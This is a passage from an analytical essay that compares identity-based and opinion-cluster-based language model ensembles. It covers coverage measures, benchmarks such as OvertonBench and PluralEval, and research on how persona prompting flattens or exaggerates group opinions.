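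Their results with nine prompted language models follow this pattern. One prompt included no demographics, another included the rater's traits, and a third also instructed the model to reason about how those traits might affect the rater's reaction.

| Target and measure | No demographics | Traits given | Traits with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals: balanced accuracy (higher is better, chance is 0.5) | 0.587 | 0.589 | 0.588 |
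| Groups: squared error (lower is better) | 0.263 | 0.230 | 0.235 |
| Whole population: squared error (lower is better) | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.128 |

The gains for groups and populations may overstate what the models know about demographics. Without traits, a model receives the same input for every rater, so its yes-or-no answers probably vary little, and averaging them gives a poor estimate of a divided population. Adding traits may help partly by making the answers vary. Wang and colleagues also found that including a rater's traits improved the models' estimates of how people in general would react, which shouldn't depend on who the rater is.

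In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender. After adjusting for country, age, politics and ethnicity, the researchers found that men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Yet neither men nor women agreed much among themselves. Both groups scored 0.38 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The other groups the researchers examined scored between 0.33 and 0.44.

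An ensemble can use such a difference if it reports it as a difference between averages. A member representing women could accurately state that women tend to find these responses more toxic, but it would often be wrong about a particular woman's reaction. In an article for ProMarket, Desmet and Wacziarg caution against dismissing small divides, because countries where values differ more along ethnic lines tend to have more civil conflict and fewer public goods, even though ethnicity explains little of the variation in values in most of these countries. A designer who dropped every identity that predicts individuals poorly could leave out a division with serious political consequences.

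## Which unit covers more of the reasonable views

A grouping that predicts individuals' views poorly can still bring every view into an answer, so coverage has to be measured separately. Coverage depends on what each ensemble member represents and on whether a member may state several views or only one.

### Coverage and validity

Let W be the set of reasonable viewpoints on a question and M the set of viewpoints that an answer presents. Coverage is then |W ∩ M| ÷ |W|, where W ∩ M contains the viewpoints found in both sets and the bars mean "number of". The second measure that Wu and Bodhwani use has a different denominator:

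validity = |W ∩ M| ÷ |M|

The weighted score of Poole-Dayan and colleagues counts people instead of viewpoints:

weighted coverage = Σ pᵥ, summed over the viewpoints v in W ∩ M

where pᵥ is the share of people who hold viewpoint v.

In the congestion charge example, 38 of the 100 residents want the charge (A), 38 reject it (B) and 24 accept it only with rebates (C).

| Ensemble | Positions in the answer | Coverage | Weighted coverage | Validity |
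|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two residence members, each stating its commonest view | A, B | 0.67 | 0.76 | 1 |
| Two residence members, each reporting its spread of views | A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three position members | A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three position members and one invented view | A, B, C and a ban on all cars | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

Position C is missing from the first row because it ranks last among urban residents and second among rural ones. In the second row, the residence members do as well as the position members. Either residence member alone would have covered all three positions, since all three occur in both places. The improvement comes from letting a member report more than one view and has little to do with residence. In the tests of Demographic Pluralism, too, dropping the groups did less harm than limiting each group to one view.

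Increasing coverage can reduce validity. Yang and colleagues observed a small drop in their creative tasks when they raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random. When models generated uses for everyday objects, their average coverage of human responses rose from 21% to almost 50%, while their validity, the share of outputs that resembled any human response, fell from 97% to 92%. A fresh sample of people scored only 90% on validity, so a score slightly below 100% is not a concern.

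All these formulas work only if somebody can tell whether an answer contains a viewpoint. A sentence such as "the city must balance clean air against the needs of drivers" could count as A, B or C. Fu and colleagues therefore match each perspective in an answer to at most one reference viewpoint, and vice versa.

### OvertonBench

The coverage gains reported for *Modular Pluralism* came from a classifier that compared answers with a list of values, so they don't show whether anybody felt represented. Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked people this directly for their benchmark, OvertonBench, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. Their 1,208 participants matched the US census on age, gender and ethnicity, and were also balanced by political party. Each participant took three of the 60 questions, of which 15 concern political disputes such as tariffs and the death penalty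 and 45 cover subjects such as religion, family and work.

For each question, participants voted on at least ten of one another's statements, which were 75 to 300 characters long. The first participants voted on statements from a pilot study or, for the 45 non-political questions, statements written by a language model. The researchers then grouped participants with an adapted version of the Polis method, which leaves missing votes empty, compares two people only on statements both voted on, and allows many more than five groups. This produced an average of 9.6 clusters per political question and 7.1 per non-political question. Each cluster counts as one viewpoint, and an answer covers it if the cluster's members rate the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

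The researchers report that participants approved of 85% of the statements by others in their own cluster and 49% of those by people outside it, as evidence that the clusters are meaningful. Some of that gap is guaranteed, because the researchers formed the clusters from the same votes.

| Answer | Coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring model (Gemma 3-27B) | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Average of eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
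| Highest-scoring model (DeepSeek V3) | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Best of the eight answers for each viewpoint | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Hypothetical answer covering one viewpoint per question (the largest, for the weighted score) | 0.17 | 0.52 |

On the weighted measure, seven of the eight models did worse than a hypothetical answer that satisfied only the largest cluster. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings vary more in a large cluster, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach. On gun control, an extreme case, seven models covered none of the six viewpoints, not even the demand for stricter laws that 61% of participants shared. These participants probably found their view in at least some of the answers but thought it was put poorly or half-heartedly. A text classifier would miss that failure of representation.

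To score newer models without recruiting more people, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict participants' ratings on the 15 political questions. Grok-4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19. OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the original eight models, still scored highest at 0.36. All of these models date from 2025. The predicted ratings put the original models in much the same order as human ratings had (a correlation of 0.88), but they overstated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 0.10. That is a large error, since the eight models' scores from human ratings spanned only 0.14, so small differences between the newer models mean little. Still, the scores suggest that a more capable model won't necessarily cover more views.

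### Clusters of one person

Each OvertonBench question had about 60 participants (1,208 × 3 ÷ 60). The largest cluster held 52% of them on average, or roughly 32 people. The other 28 or so were spread over six or seven clusters, averaging about four people each.

The clustering could also put a person in a cluster alone, and the published scores imply that it often did. The question about gay conversion therapy had 13 clusters, and several models covered two of them, which together contained 82% of participants. The scores are consistent with 61 participants. If there were 61, the two clusters held 50 people, which leaves one person for each of the other 11 clusters.

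The unweighted score can therefore be misleading. On whether Russia is an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick each covered four of eight viewpoints, for an unweighted score of 0.50. Claude's weighted score was 0.07 and Llama's was 0.86, because Claude's four viewpoints belonged to four of the 59 people and Llama's to 51.

A one-person cluster also counts as covered whenever that person happens to click 4 or 5. In the pooled figure of 0.69, each such person has eight chances to do so, so some of the gain from combining models may be luck. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found the same top three models at other cut-offs between 3.6 and 4, but that check doesn't address cluster size.

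OvertonBench has a more basic problem as a way to compare the two units, because it defines viewpoints as opinion clusters. If a designer built one ensemble member from each cluster, every member would target exactly the viewpoint that the benchmark measures, whereas a member for women or for Catholics would score only to the extent that its group's views happened to satisfy some cluster. If the benchmark averaged ratings by party or age group instead, identity-based members would have the advantage.

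One way to avoid this problem is to drop the groups and count the individuals who feel represented. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) describes a trial of this kind on abortion policy, in which 84 of 100 US residents felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented by a set of five statements. This figure can't be compared with OvertonBench's 0.39, since it counts people on a single topic and uses a different scale. A count of individuals also needs a breakdown to show whether the people left out share a view. In the congestion charge example, an answer with only positions A and B could satisfy 76 people out of 100, but the other 24 all want the same thing.

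### Measures that start from text

Other researchers take the reference viewpoints from what people write, rather than from their votes or identities. Mundada and colleagues developed PluralEval, a framework that splits the comments in a Reddit discussion into single claims, groups claims with the same meaning, and has a language model check which groups an answer expresses. They applied it to about 1,200 discussions of economics, politics and everyday moral conflicts.

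PluralEval seems to be a fairer test than OvertonBench because neither kind of unit defines the reference set. But it counts claims, and a person's position usually contains several. A resident who wants rebates might claim that traffic is too heavy, that a flat charge hurts low earners, and that rebates would fix this. Members for A and B could together supply the first two claims and still leave out the resident's position.

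The matching is also lenient. In a reply to a reviewer, Mundada and colleagues report that the language model agreed with human annotators on 80% of 100 test pairs, and that most of its errors were matching opinions on the same topic that differed subtly. They argue that their comparisons still hold because this affects every model alike. That is less reassuring for a comparison of units, because conditional positions are the easiest to merge with others. "Charge drivers" might pass for "charge drivers, with rebates", and position C would then count as covered when it wasn't. The same reviewer asked whether people perceive answers with higher scores as more pluralistic, which remains an open question. Mundada and colleagues reply that judges would first have to know every view in the discussion. They also accept that Reddit's users are not representative of the public.

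*PERSPECTRA* (2026) tested language models on arguments from the debate site Kialo and from Reddit, and found that the models overestimate the number of viewpoints. An inflated count makes the denominator of the coverage ratio too large, so an answer that contains every real view can look incomplete.

In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) looked for viewpoints that nobody states outright. They took book reviews from Goodreads and grouped sentences that make similar points, such as complaints about the ending. They then grouped reviews that make a similar mix of points into perspectives. For each book, they used 1,000 human reviews to define the sentence groups and another 500 as a comparison for the models. Some models and prompts came close to covering the full range of perspectives but underrepresented the rarer ones. Measuring coverage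 alone would have missed this, because a point counts as covered even if it appears in only one of a hundred reviews.

Majer and colleagues also had models write reviews in the voices of 300 different personas. With GPT-4.1, this made the reviews less repetitive than ordinary prompting did. Describing a person in the prompt can evidently move a model away from its default output, whether or not real people who fit the description would write such reviews.

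### The effective number of voices

A designer may also want to know how many different things an ensemble says, before asking whether people hold those views. Counting members overstates this if some of them repeat each other. Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026), in *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, used a measure called the Vendi Score. It starts from a table of similarities between every pair of outputs, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common. The table is divided by the number of outputs n, and the score is

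V = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. They add up to 1 and show how far the outputs vary in independent directions. The score is 1 if all outputs are identical and n if they have nothing in common. For two outputs with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2, so a similarity of 0.8 gives 0.9 and 0.1, and a score of 1.38 voices.

Vega-Barbas and colleagues gave 16 models from ten families 15 invented psychotherapy cases, a task they chose because therapists can reasonably read the same case in different ways. The prompt asked for a committed reading rather than a neutral consensus. On average, the 16 models produced the equivalent of 1.69 voices, while repeated runs of one model produced 1.43, so the 15 additional models added about a quarter of a voice. This comparison is more informative than the 1.69 alone, because both numbers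 depend on how similarity is measured and texts about the same case will resemble each other anyway. The model that stood out most also changed with the makeup of the panel, so a designer can't identify one reliably dissenting model and add it to every ensemble.

Those models had no groups to represent, so members with real differences in their data could do better. The score can still mislead anyone using it to choose a unit. The two residence members that report their full spread of views would write similar texts, since both mention all three positions. They would count as little more than one voice even though they cover every position, while three members with wild opinions that nobody holds would score close to three.

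### Representation without fixed groups

One can also choose a representative set of statements directly from the votes, without sorting people into clusters. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) points out that Polis's main list shows the statements with the most support among those who saw them. A large group can fill such a list. If 60 of 100 residents agree with the same five statements and the other 40 agree with five different ones, a list of five will contain only the larger group's statements. Polis tries to correct for this by also showing statements that distinguish each cluster.

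Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, has a guarantee called *justified representation*. If n people vote on a list with k places, then whenever a group of at least n/k people all agree with some statement, the list must include a statement that at least one member of the group agrees with. With 100 voters and five places, the threshold is 20, so the guarantee covers the 40 residents. It also covers the 24 who want rebates, if they all agree with some statement. With four places, the threshold rises to 25 and the guarantee no longer covers those 24.

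In a randomized trial on a nationally representative sample, Venkat (2024), in *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, compared a social choice method, Polis's k-means clusters, and a method that chose statements that don't contradict one another. Participants judged how well the resulting summaries represented their concerns, and the social choice method consistently beat Polis. This is a reason not to treat k-means clusters as the best use of votes. It isn't evidence against using votes, since the social choice method relies on them too. The trial didn't include identity-based groups.

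A designer could apply the result by building members around the chosen statements and the people who agree with them. Several members could then represent the same person, which a fixed cluster doesn't allow. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) argues that justified representation has several advantages over demographic representation for ranking comments. An obvious one is that nobody has to decide in advance which identities matter. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) also requires the chosen opinions to be diverse, again using only votes. It cites evidence that language model summaries underrepresent minority voices, so an ensemble may do better to quote some of the chosen statements than to paraphrase them all.

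### What each unit misses

If each member of an ensemble represents an identity group and states only that group's most common view, the ensemble omits any view that isn't the most common in at least one group. Using smaller groups helps if the view is concentrated in one of them. For example, Position C (rebates) might be the most common view among low-income rural residents, and adding a member for them would restore it to the ensemble. But if 24% of every group wants rebates, no choice of traits will make C the most common view in any group.

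Most single traits explain only a few per cent of the variation in people's values, so the mix of views in most groups resembles the mix in the whole population. Ensemble members representing men, women, the young and the old will therefore tend to state the same majority view, and adding more such members will not widen the range of views covered. Letting each member report the spread of views in its group fixes this in principle, provided that the builder has evidence of the spread or the language model can guess it.

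Opinion clusters handle scattered minorities better, because they group people by their views regardless of where they live. They do worse with small groups. Suppose 25 of the 1,000 people in a consultation (2.5%) want an exemption for taxis, and 20 of them are among the 30 taxi drivers taking part. Polis, which has a limit of five groups, would almost certainly absorb the 25 into a larger cluster. An ensemble member representing taxi drivers would give the exemption as its main view.

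Clusters also miss people who never took part. If 5% of the population holds a view, a random sample of 60 people has about a 5% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of including nobody who holds it. For a view held by 1%, the chance is 55%. Real consultations aren't random samples, and a group that distrusts the organizers may be absent no matter how many people vote.

Finally, residents can vote only on statements that someone has submitted. If nobody submits one about rebates, the 24 residents who want them can vote only on the charge itself, and will probably end up scattered between its supporters and opponents. Wu and Bodhwani stress that later training or weighting cannot recover options that nobody offered. A persona-prompted member doesn't have this limit, because its language model was trained on text about congestion charges in other cities and might well propose rebates when asked to answer as a low-paid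 driver. The proposal would still need checking with real drivers before it could count as their view. Such members could sensibly be used to write opening statements, which participants can then reject.

### Popular views and reasonable views

OvertonBench, PluralEval and the book review study all take their reference viewpoints from what people say or support. Sorensen and colleagues also count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it, but none of the three measures checks for such evidence.

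A test based only on popular support can admit unreasonable views. Suppose 30% of residents believe that the congestion charge has closed the city's hospital, which is still open. That answer is unreasonable however many people give it, because anyone can check it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues reduce the problem by choosing questions about values that facts can't settle. But people often support a policy because of a factual belief, so a cluster can hold a reasonable position for a false reason. The ensemble member representing that cluster should then present the position and correct the claim. Moral views are harder to judge, because a popular demand to take rights away from a minority can't be checked like a hospital closure. Sorensen and colleagues leave such exclusions to the designer, and a coverage score can't measure whether the designer chose well.

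Selecting views by how much public support they have can also leave out reasonable ones. A forecast that the charge will push traffic into the suburbs may have good evidence behind it but be known to only a handful of transport economists, who are too few to form a cluster in a public vote. An ensemble member representing their profession could supply the forecast, so an identity group chosen for its expertise can add reasonable views that neither opinion clusters nor demographic groups can.

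One-person clusters raise the opposite difficulty. A single participant in 61 is hardly a significant share, yet OvertonBench counts that person's view as part of the window regardless of the evidence for it. The person may have a good argument or may have voted carelessly. Weighting clusters by size reduces this problem, but then a small minority with a good argument barely affects the score. Reporting both the weighted and unweighted scores, and reading what people in the smallest clusters wrote, is better than relying on either score alone.

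### A direct test

None of these studies compares the coverage of an identity-based ensemble with that of a cluster-based one. Wu and Bodhwani surveyed 70 works published up to mid-October 2026. The four studies of Overton pluralism that met their criteria all measured it against a whole population rather than against the views within particular subgroups. For now, the case for either unit rests on indirect evidence and on calculations like the one for the congestion charge.

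A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could build both ensembles from the same people's data, with the same number of members and the same limit on how many views each may state. The combined answers should be equally long, since a longer answer has room for more views. People whose votes were not used to build either ensemble would then rate how well each answer represented them. The researchers could report the share who felt represented overall, by identity, and by opinion cluster. If the cluster-based ensemble did better only in the breakdown by cluster, its advantage would come from how the results were counted.

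## Which unit resists stereotyping better

An ensemble can cover every reasonable view and still misrepresent the people to whom it attributes them. "Stereotyping" is a loose name for at least four faults, which can occur separately. In the congestion charge example, 50% of urban residents and 20% of rural residents want the charge. An ensemble with one member for each place could go wrong in these ways:

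- *A wrong average.* The urban member reports that 70% of urban residents want the charge.
- *Flattening.* The urban member argues for the charge whenever anyone asks, as though no urban resident disagreed.
- *An exaggerated difference.* The two members put support at 65% and 5%, which doubles the gap from 30 points to 60.
- *Treating a trait as the cause of a view.* The urban member gets the figures right but explains that people want the charge because they are city people. The real reason may be that fewer of them own cars, and rural residents without cars may want the charge just as much.

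### Measuring flattening

A simple measure of flattening compares two variances:

flattening ratio = variance of the member's answers ÷ variance of the answers of the people it represents

A ratio of 1 means the member's answers vary as much as the people's, and 0 means the member gives the same answer every time. Suppose half of a group rates the charge 2 out of 10 and the other half rates it 8. The average is 5 and the variance is 9. If the member's answers are split evenly between 4 and 6, the average is still 5 but the variance is 1, so the ratio is 0.11. The ratio is undefined when everyone in the group agrees. For example, the 38 residents who want the charge all agree about it, so the ratio is undefined for them on that question.

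The ratio has to compare people within one group, because a figure for a whole population can hide flattening. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 personas, each from one real participant in the European Social Survey. Each persona's profile listed the participant's country, nine facts about their life and 21 personal values. Two models then answered 15 attitude questions as each persona. The table splits the variance of the answers into the part the profile predicts and the rest, scaled so that the total variance of the real answers is 1.

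| Variance | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable from the profile | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Not predictable from the profile | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

The second row, which approximates the variation among people with the same profile, gives ratios of 0.32 for Gemini and 0.18 for GPT-5-mini, so both models flattened that variation heavily. The totals look better (0.872 for Gemini) because the models also exaggerated the differences between profiles, which partly offset the flattening.

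The same study also found that the models' answers were closer to the typical answer for a profile than those of real people with that profile. An ensemble member that only has to state its group's typical view may therefore do reasonably well, as long as nobody assumes the whole group holds that view.

### Why identity labels lead to stereotypes

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, attribute the stereotypes that identity labels produce to how language models are trained. People rarely state their identity when they write, so text that names a group may well come from people outside it. Training also rewards a model for predicting the most likely text, which favours a group's most common answer over the range of its answers.

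The study tested both ideas with 3,200 participants in the United States and 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, while others imagined how a member of another group would answer. The researchers then used six measures to check which set of answers four models' responses resembled more.

When asked what it is like to belong to the group in American society, the models gave answers significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people. On political questions, the models were closer to the imitations in 32 of 48 comparisons for nonbinary people but in only 15 for White people, so the problem depends on the group and the question. GPT-4 also treated traits as causes of the answers it gave.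 When answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote that it couldn't fully see images of crowds at the border.

Almost all the models also gave less varied answers than people did. Across 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five possible answer categories.

Those models date from 2023, but the problem persists in newer ones. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) gave questions from two national surveys to 640 Korean personas. With GPT-6-sol, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked an identical pair of options 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real respondents. The personas were also unreliable on differences between demographic groups. In 110 comparisons, they got the direction of the difference right 49 times and reversed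 it 51 times, with 10 ties.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measured exaggeration with a stereotyping index:

index = share of variation a trait explains in the model − share it explains among people

In the US General Social Survey, people's political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles, compared with 60% to 69% in the models. This case is extreme. The median index on that survey was between 0.03 and 0.10, depending on the model and the prompt. Larger models generally did no better than the smallest one. The index also does not distinguish between two faults, because a trait explains more of the variation if groups move apart or if the people within them become more alike.

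*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports a different distortion, in which models often gave very similar answers for groups that disagree in reality. Because of this and the reversals in the Korean study, a designer can't correct a persona ensemble by shrinking every difference between groups by the same factor.

### What happens when a model receives a rater's profile

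*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) examined how a profile containing one or two of a rater's traits changes a model's answers. The study used 7,210 texts that 971 people had rated for intimacy, offensiveness or politeness. For each text, 23 open-weight models gave a probability for each of five ratings, first without a profile and then with one. Eleven of the models were base models, trained only to predict text, and 12 had received further training to follow instructions.

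Without a profile, the models were closest to White and college-educated raters. The table shows how a profile changed the instruction-tuned models' ratings of offensiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1. A faithful model would shift its rating by about as much as the group differs from the average.

| Group in the profile | Group's real difference from the average | Shift in the models' rating |
|---|---|---|
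| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

The models exaggerated the difference for Black raters by about half and produced one for women that real raters did not show. Telling a model to rate as a Black person made its ratings less like those of real Black raters, by 0.074 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. That equals moving a further 30% of the probability one step in the wrong direction on the five-step rating scale. Base models' ratings, by contrast, moved closer on average to those of every racial and gender group, so instruction tuning may be part of the cause.

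A better match after adding a profile doesn't prove that the model has learned anything about the group. On politeness, the models' ratings started too low, and adding profiles improved the match mainly by raising those ratings. Asian raters found the texts less polite than the average rater did, yet adding their profile also raised the models' ratings.

Which groups fare worst depends on what researchers measure. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found more stereotyped wording and less variety in self-descriptions by nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas. On survey opinions, however, Black personas were closest to the real answers and White personas furthest.

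### Beliefs that come as a package

Stereotyping can also affect how a person's opinions fit together. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compares 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. Barrie and Cerina measure *constraint*, or how tightly a population's attitudes are linked, partly by the share of variation that the first principal component explains.

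Constraint was substantially higher among the personas than among people. The models overemphasized the main dimension of disagreement and missed secondary ones. Controlling for the personas' traits reduced constraint far more for models than for people, which suggests that the models infer much of a persona's set of opinions from its demographics. Suchecki and Florès found a similar pattern in Europe, where people's answers varied along nearly ten effective dimensions and the models' along about five.

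In the congestion charge example, eight of the 38 residents who want the charge oppose turning parking spaces into cycle lanes. If a model treats both measures as parts of one green package, that combination of opinions disappears from the ensemble, though each may still appear separately.

Checking one question at a time won't reveal whether a model's answers correlate the way people's do. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning a model on demographic data matched people's answers to single questions better than persona prompting did, but neither method reproduced those correlations. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends treating a belief structure that is cleaner than the human one as a failure. That is a sensible rule for ensembles, where unusually coherent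 members might otherwise look like a success.

### Whether opinion clusters escape

Describing an opinion cluster as, say, "people who want the charge" doesn't attribute an opinion to urban residents or pensioners, an advantage that identity-based groups lack. The designer also knows how the people in a cluster voted, so the model doesn't have to guess the average or spread of their views on the statements they voted on, but a survey of an identity-based group provides this information too.

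A cluster's average can describe almost nobody in it. Suppose each person in a cluster either agrees or disagrees with each of ten statements, with a 70% chance of agreeing with each one, independently of the others. An ensemble member that agrees with all ten matches the majority on every statement, but only about 2.8% of the people (0.7¹⁰) hold that combination of views. If the designer uses the cluster centre instead, the average vote on each statement is 0.4 on a scale from −1 to +1, which is a mild agreement that nobody in the cluster expressed.

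An opinion cluster can still be flattened on a different subject. The 24 residents who want rebates agree about the charge but split evenly over cycle lanes. A member that always supports the lanes on their behalf has a flattening ratio of 0 on that question. An urban member could also have a ratio of 0 if it always gave the same answer.

Naming a cluster "the libertarians" risks caricature, just as putting "conservative" in a member's prompt does. *CoMPosT* (2023) defines a caricature as a simulation that is easy to tell apart from a generic one and that exaggerates the persona's characteristics. In simulated tweets, Democrat and Republican personas scored 0.94 and 0.88 out of 1 for how easily they could be told apart from a generic simulation, and the Republican ones were more exaggerated on average. "Liberal" and "conservative" are also names for sets of opinions, and they led to some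 of the largest distortions on the stereotyping index for political views.

Outsiders also write about political camps. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) draws on surveys in which partisans overestimated the other side's hostility and its willingness to subvert democracy. If internet text contains the same errors, they will distort a model's portrayal of a named opinion cluster, much as outsiders' errors distort its portrayal of an identity group.

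Leaving out a group's name doesn't prevent stereotyping, because models can also give too much weight to individual opinions. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) turned US survey answers into persona statements and let the personas interact on a simulated social network. With full personas, the network split almost completely by party. When the researchers removed statements about party, past vote, and people or institutions the persona loved or hated, ties between the parties approached those in real Twitter networks. The reduced personas still included an ideology and the issues that mattered to them.

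One suggested explanation for the personas' polarization is that a survey records a person's position but not how much the person cares about it, whereas a model may treat every statement in a prompt as an instruction that always applies. The same could happen with a cluster's votes. If a resident clicked "agree" on night buses and forgot about it, an ensemble member prompted with that vote could bring up night buses in every answer. Adding non-political preferences to the personas didn't reduce the polarization, so adding harmless details to a cluster's prompt probably won't help.

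The European personas provide the most direct evidence because they included values as well as demographics. Values accounted for about a third of the predictable variation among people, but for more than half of it in Gemini and about 70% in GPT-5-mini. Withholding the strongest cue for each question did not solve the problem, since the second strongest took its place on 13 of the 15 questions.

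A cluster can also reintroduce an identity without naming it, as the OpinionQA clusters that reproduced political ideology did. Even when a cluster mixes identities, the model may infer one. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reviews research in which models inferred users' backgrounds from hints in their prompts and adapted their answers, often relying on stereotypes. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) found signs of this in constructed conversations about stereotypical topics, but cautions that its templates cover only some groups and associations.

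According to *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026), earlier research found that models sometimes replaced their assigned position with a stereotype of the persona's demographic group. Eight of the 38 residents who want the charge live in the countryside. Mentioning them in the member's prompt could shift its answers towards what the model expects of rural people. The designer can avoid this by leaving the cluster's demographic makeup out of the prompt and giving it to readers alongside the answer.

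Nobody seems to have tested clusters directly, by giving a model the votes of an unnamed cluster and computing its flattening ratio on other questions. Indirect evidence suggests that clusters are better at avoiding wrong averages on the statements people voted on, and at avoiding presenting traits as causes. It gives no reason to expect them to avoid flattening or exaggerated differences on new questions.

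### Asking for a distribution

The easiest remedy for flattening is to ask a model how a group's opinions are distributed, instead of asking it to answer as one typical member. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared three ways of getting this distribution. GPT-4's error, measured by total variation, was 0.229 when it stated percentages, 0.278 when it wrote out a sequence of 30 sample answers, and 0.550 when the researchers read off the probabilities it gave to each answer option. Assuming that every answer is equally common gives an error of 0.363.

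In a test with a biased coin, the probabilities that models assigned to "heads" and "tails" were often far off, even when the prompt stated the chance of heads. The percentages they wrote down were much more accurate. A model can therefore describe variety that it fails to produce when it answers as one person after another.

*Beyond Sociodemographic Prompting* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) also found that stated percentages usually worked best. For the leading model in each of five families, the average match with real answers was 80.1% without demographic information and 81.1% with it. Correcting the predictions that used demographic information with a regression fitted to real survey answers raised the match to 86.2%, and as few as five real examples could be enough to do this kind of correction. Some groups benefited less than others.

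Asking models to state distributions does little to reduce exaggerated differences. When Chen and colleagues did this on the US survey, the models' overall distributions came much closer to the real ones, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence falling from 0.056–0.090 to 0.011–0.023. But the median stereotyping index rose for two of the four models and fell for only one. A designer therefore has to check the differences between members as well as the ensemble's overall distribution.

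### Several perspectives per group

Running the same persona repeatedly doesn't restore a group's variety. When Suchecki and Florès asked GPT-5-mini each question three times, its answers varied only 12% as much as those of people with the same profile. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tried raising the temperature, but GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's.

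Asking for several distinct perspectives works better, as the tests of Demographic Pluralism showed. But the perspectives depend partly on how the designer obtains them. In *More Is Not More* (2026), personas either developed their positions alone over three turns or responded to each other. About 80% of the opinion clusters each method produced had no close match among the other's. Such variety may come from the procedure rather than from disagreement among real people.

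Giving the personas richer invented life stories doesn't produce that disagreement. For the Korean personas, adding four demographic traits to the prompt reduced the average error from about 40 percentage points to 30, but adding a full narrative left it at 31.

A designer who only wants to collect more views may not need identity labels. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson obtained at least as much variety from prompts based on personality types, astrological signs or random personal details as from identity labels. Such prompts can suggest views for an ensemble without attributing them to an identity group.

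### Members grounded in real people's words

Another remedy is to build members from what particular people have said about themselves. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024, updated 2026), Park, Zou and colleagues surveyed 1,052 US adults and used an AI voice interviewer to interview each of them for about two hours. Claude Opus 5.5 then answered other survey questions as each participant, based on either their demographics or their interview and survey answers.

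| Measure | Demographics | Interview and survey | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers (standard deviation, people = 1) | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the first row means the variance ratio rose from about 0.49 to 0.76. That ratio covers the whole sample, and variety within particular groups may have improved less. The other two rows show that the models' beliefs became less closely linked to one another, though they were still more closely linked than people's.

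The interviews and surveys also made the simulations less stereotyped. Simulations based on a short self-description agreed with what a model predicted from demographics 15.6 percentage points more than with the actual person. Simulations based on the full interview and survey agreed with the person 3.6 points more than with the demographic prediction.

Giving a model people's own words doesn't always reduce stereotyping. Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, simulated 1,186 users of X replying to political posts. When the models were given a user's past tweets instead of a party leaning, their replies were more consistent with the user's politics, but also more extreme and more toxic. For users without a clear leaning, the share of neutral replies in one comparison fell from 71% to 13%. These results may differ from the interview results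 because tweets are a narrow sample of what politically active people choose to post, whereas the interviews covered people's families, work and life histories.

This remedy works with either unit, because a designer can interview people from a church or from an opinion cluster. The designer should keep each interview separate and have the member report how the simulated answers are distributed, because merging ten interviews into one composite person would flatten the group again. At $60 per participant for the interview, surveys and experiments, ten people for each of three members would cost $1,800. Ten people are too few, however, to estimate a group's percentages precisely.

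## The case in political theory for representing people or representing positions

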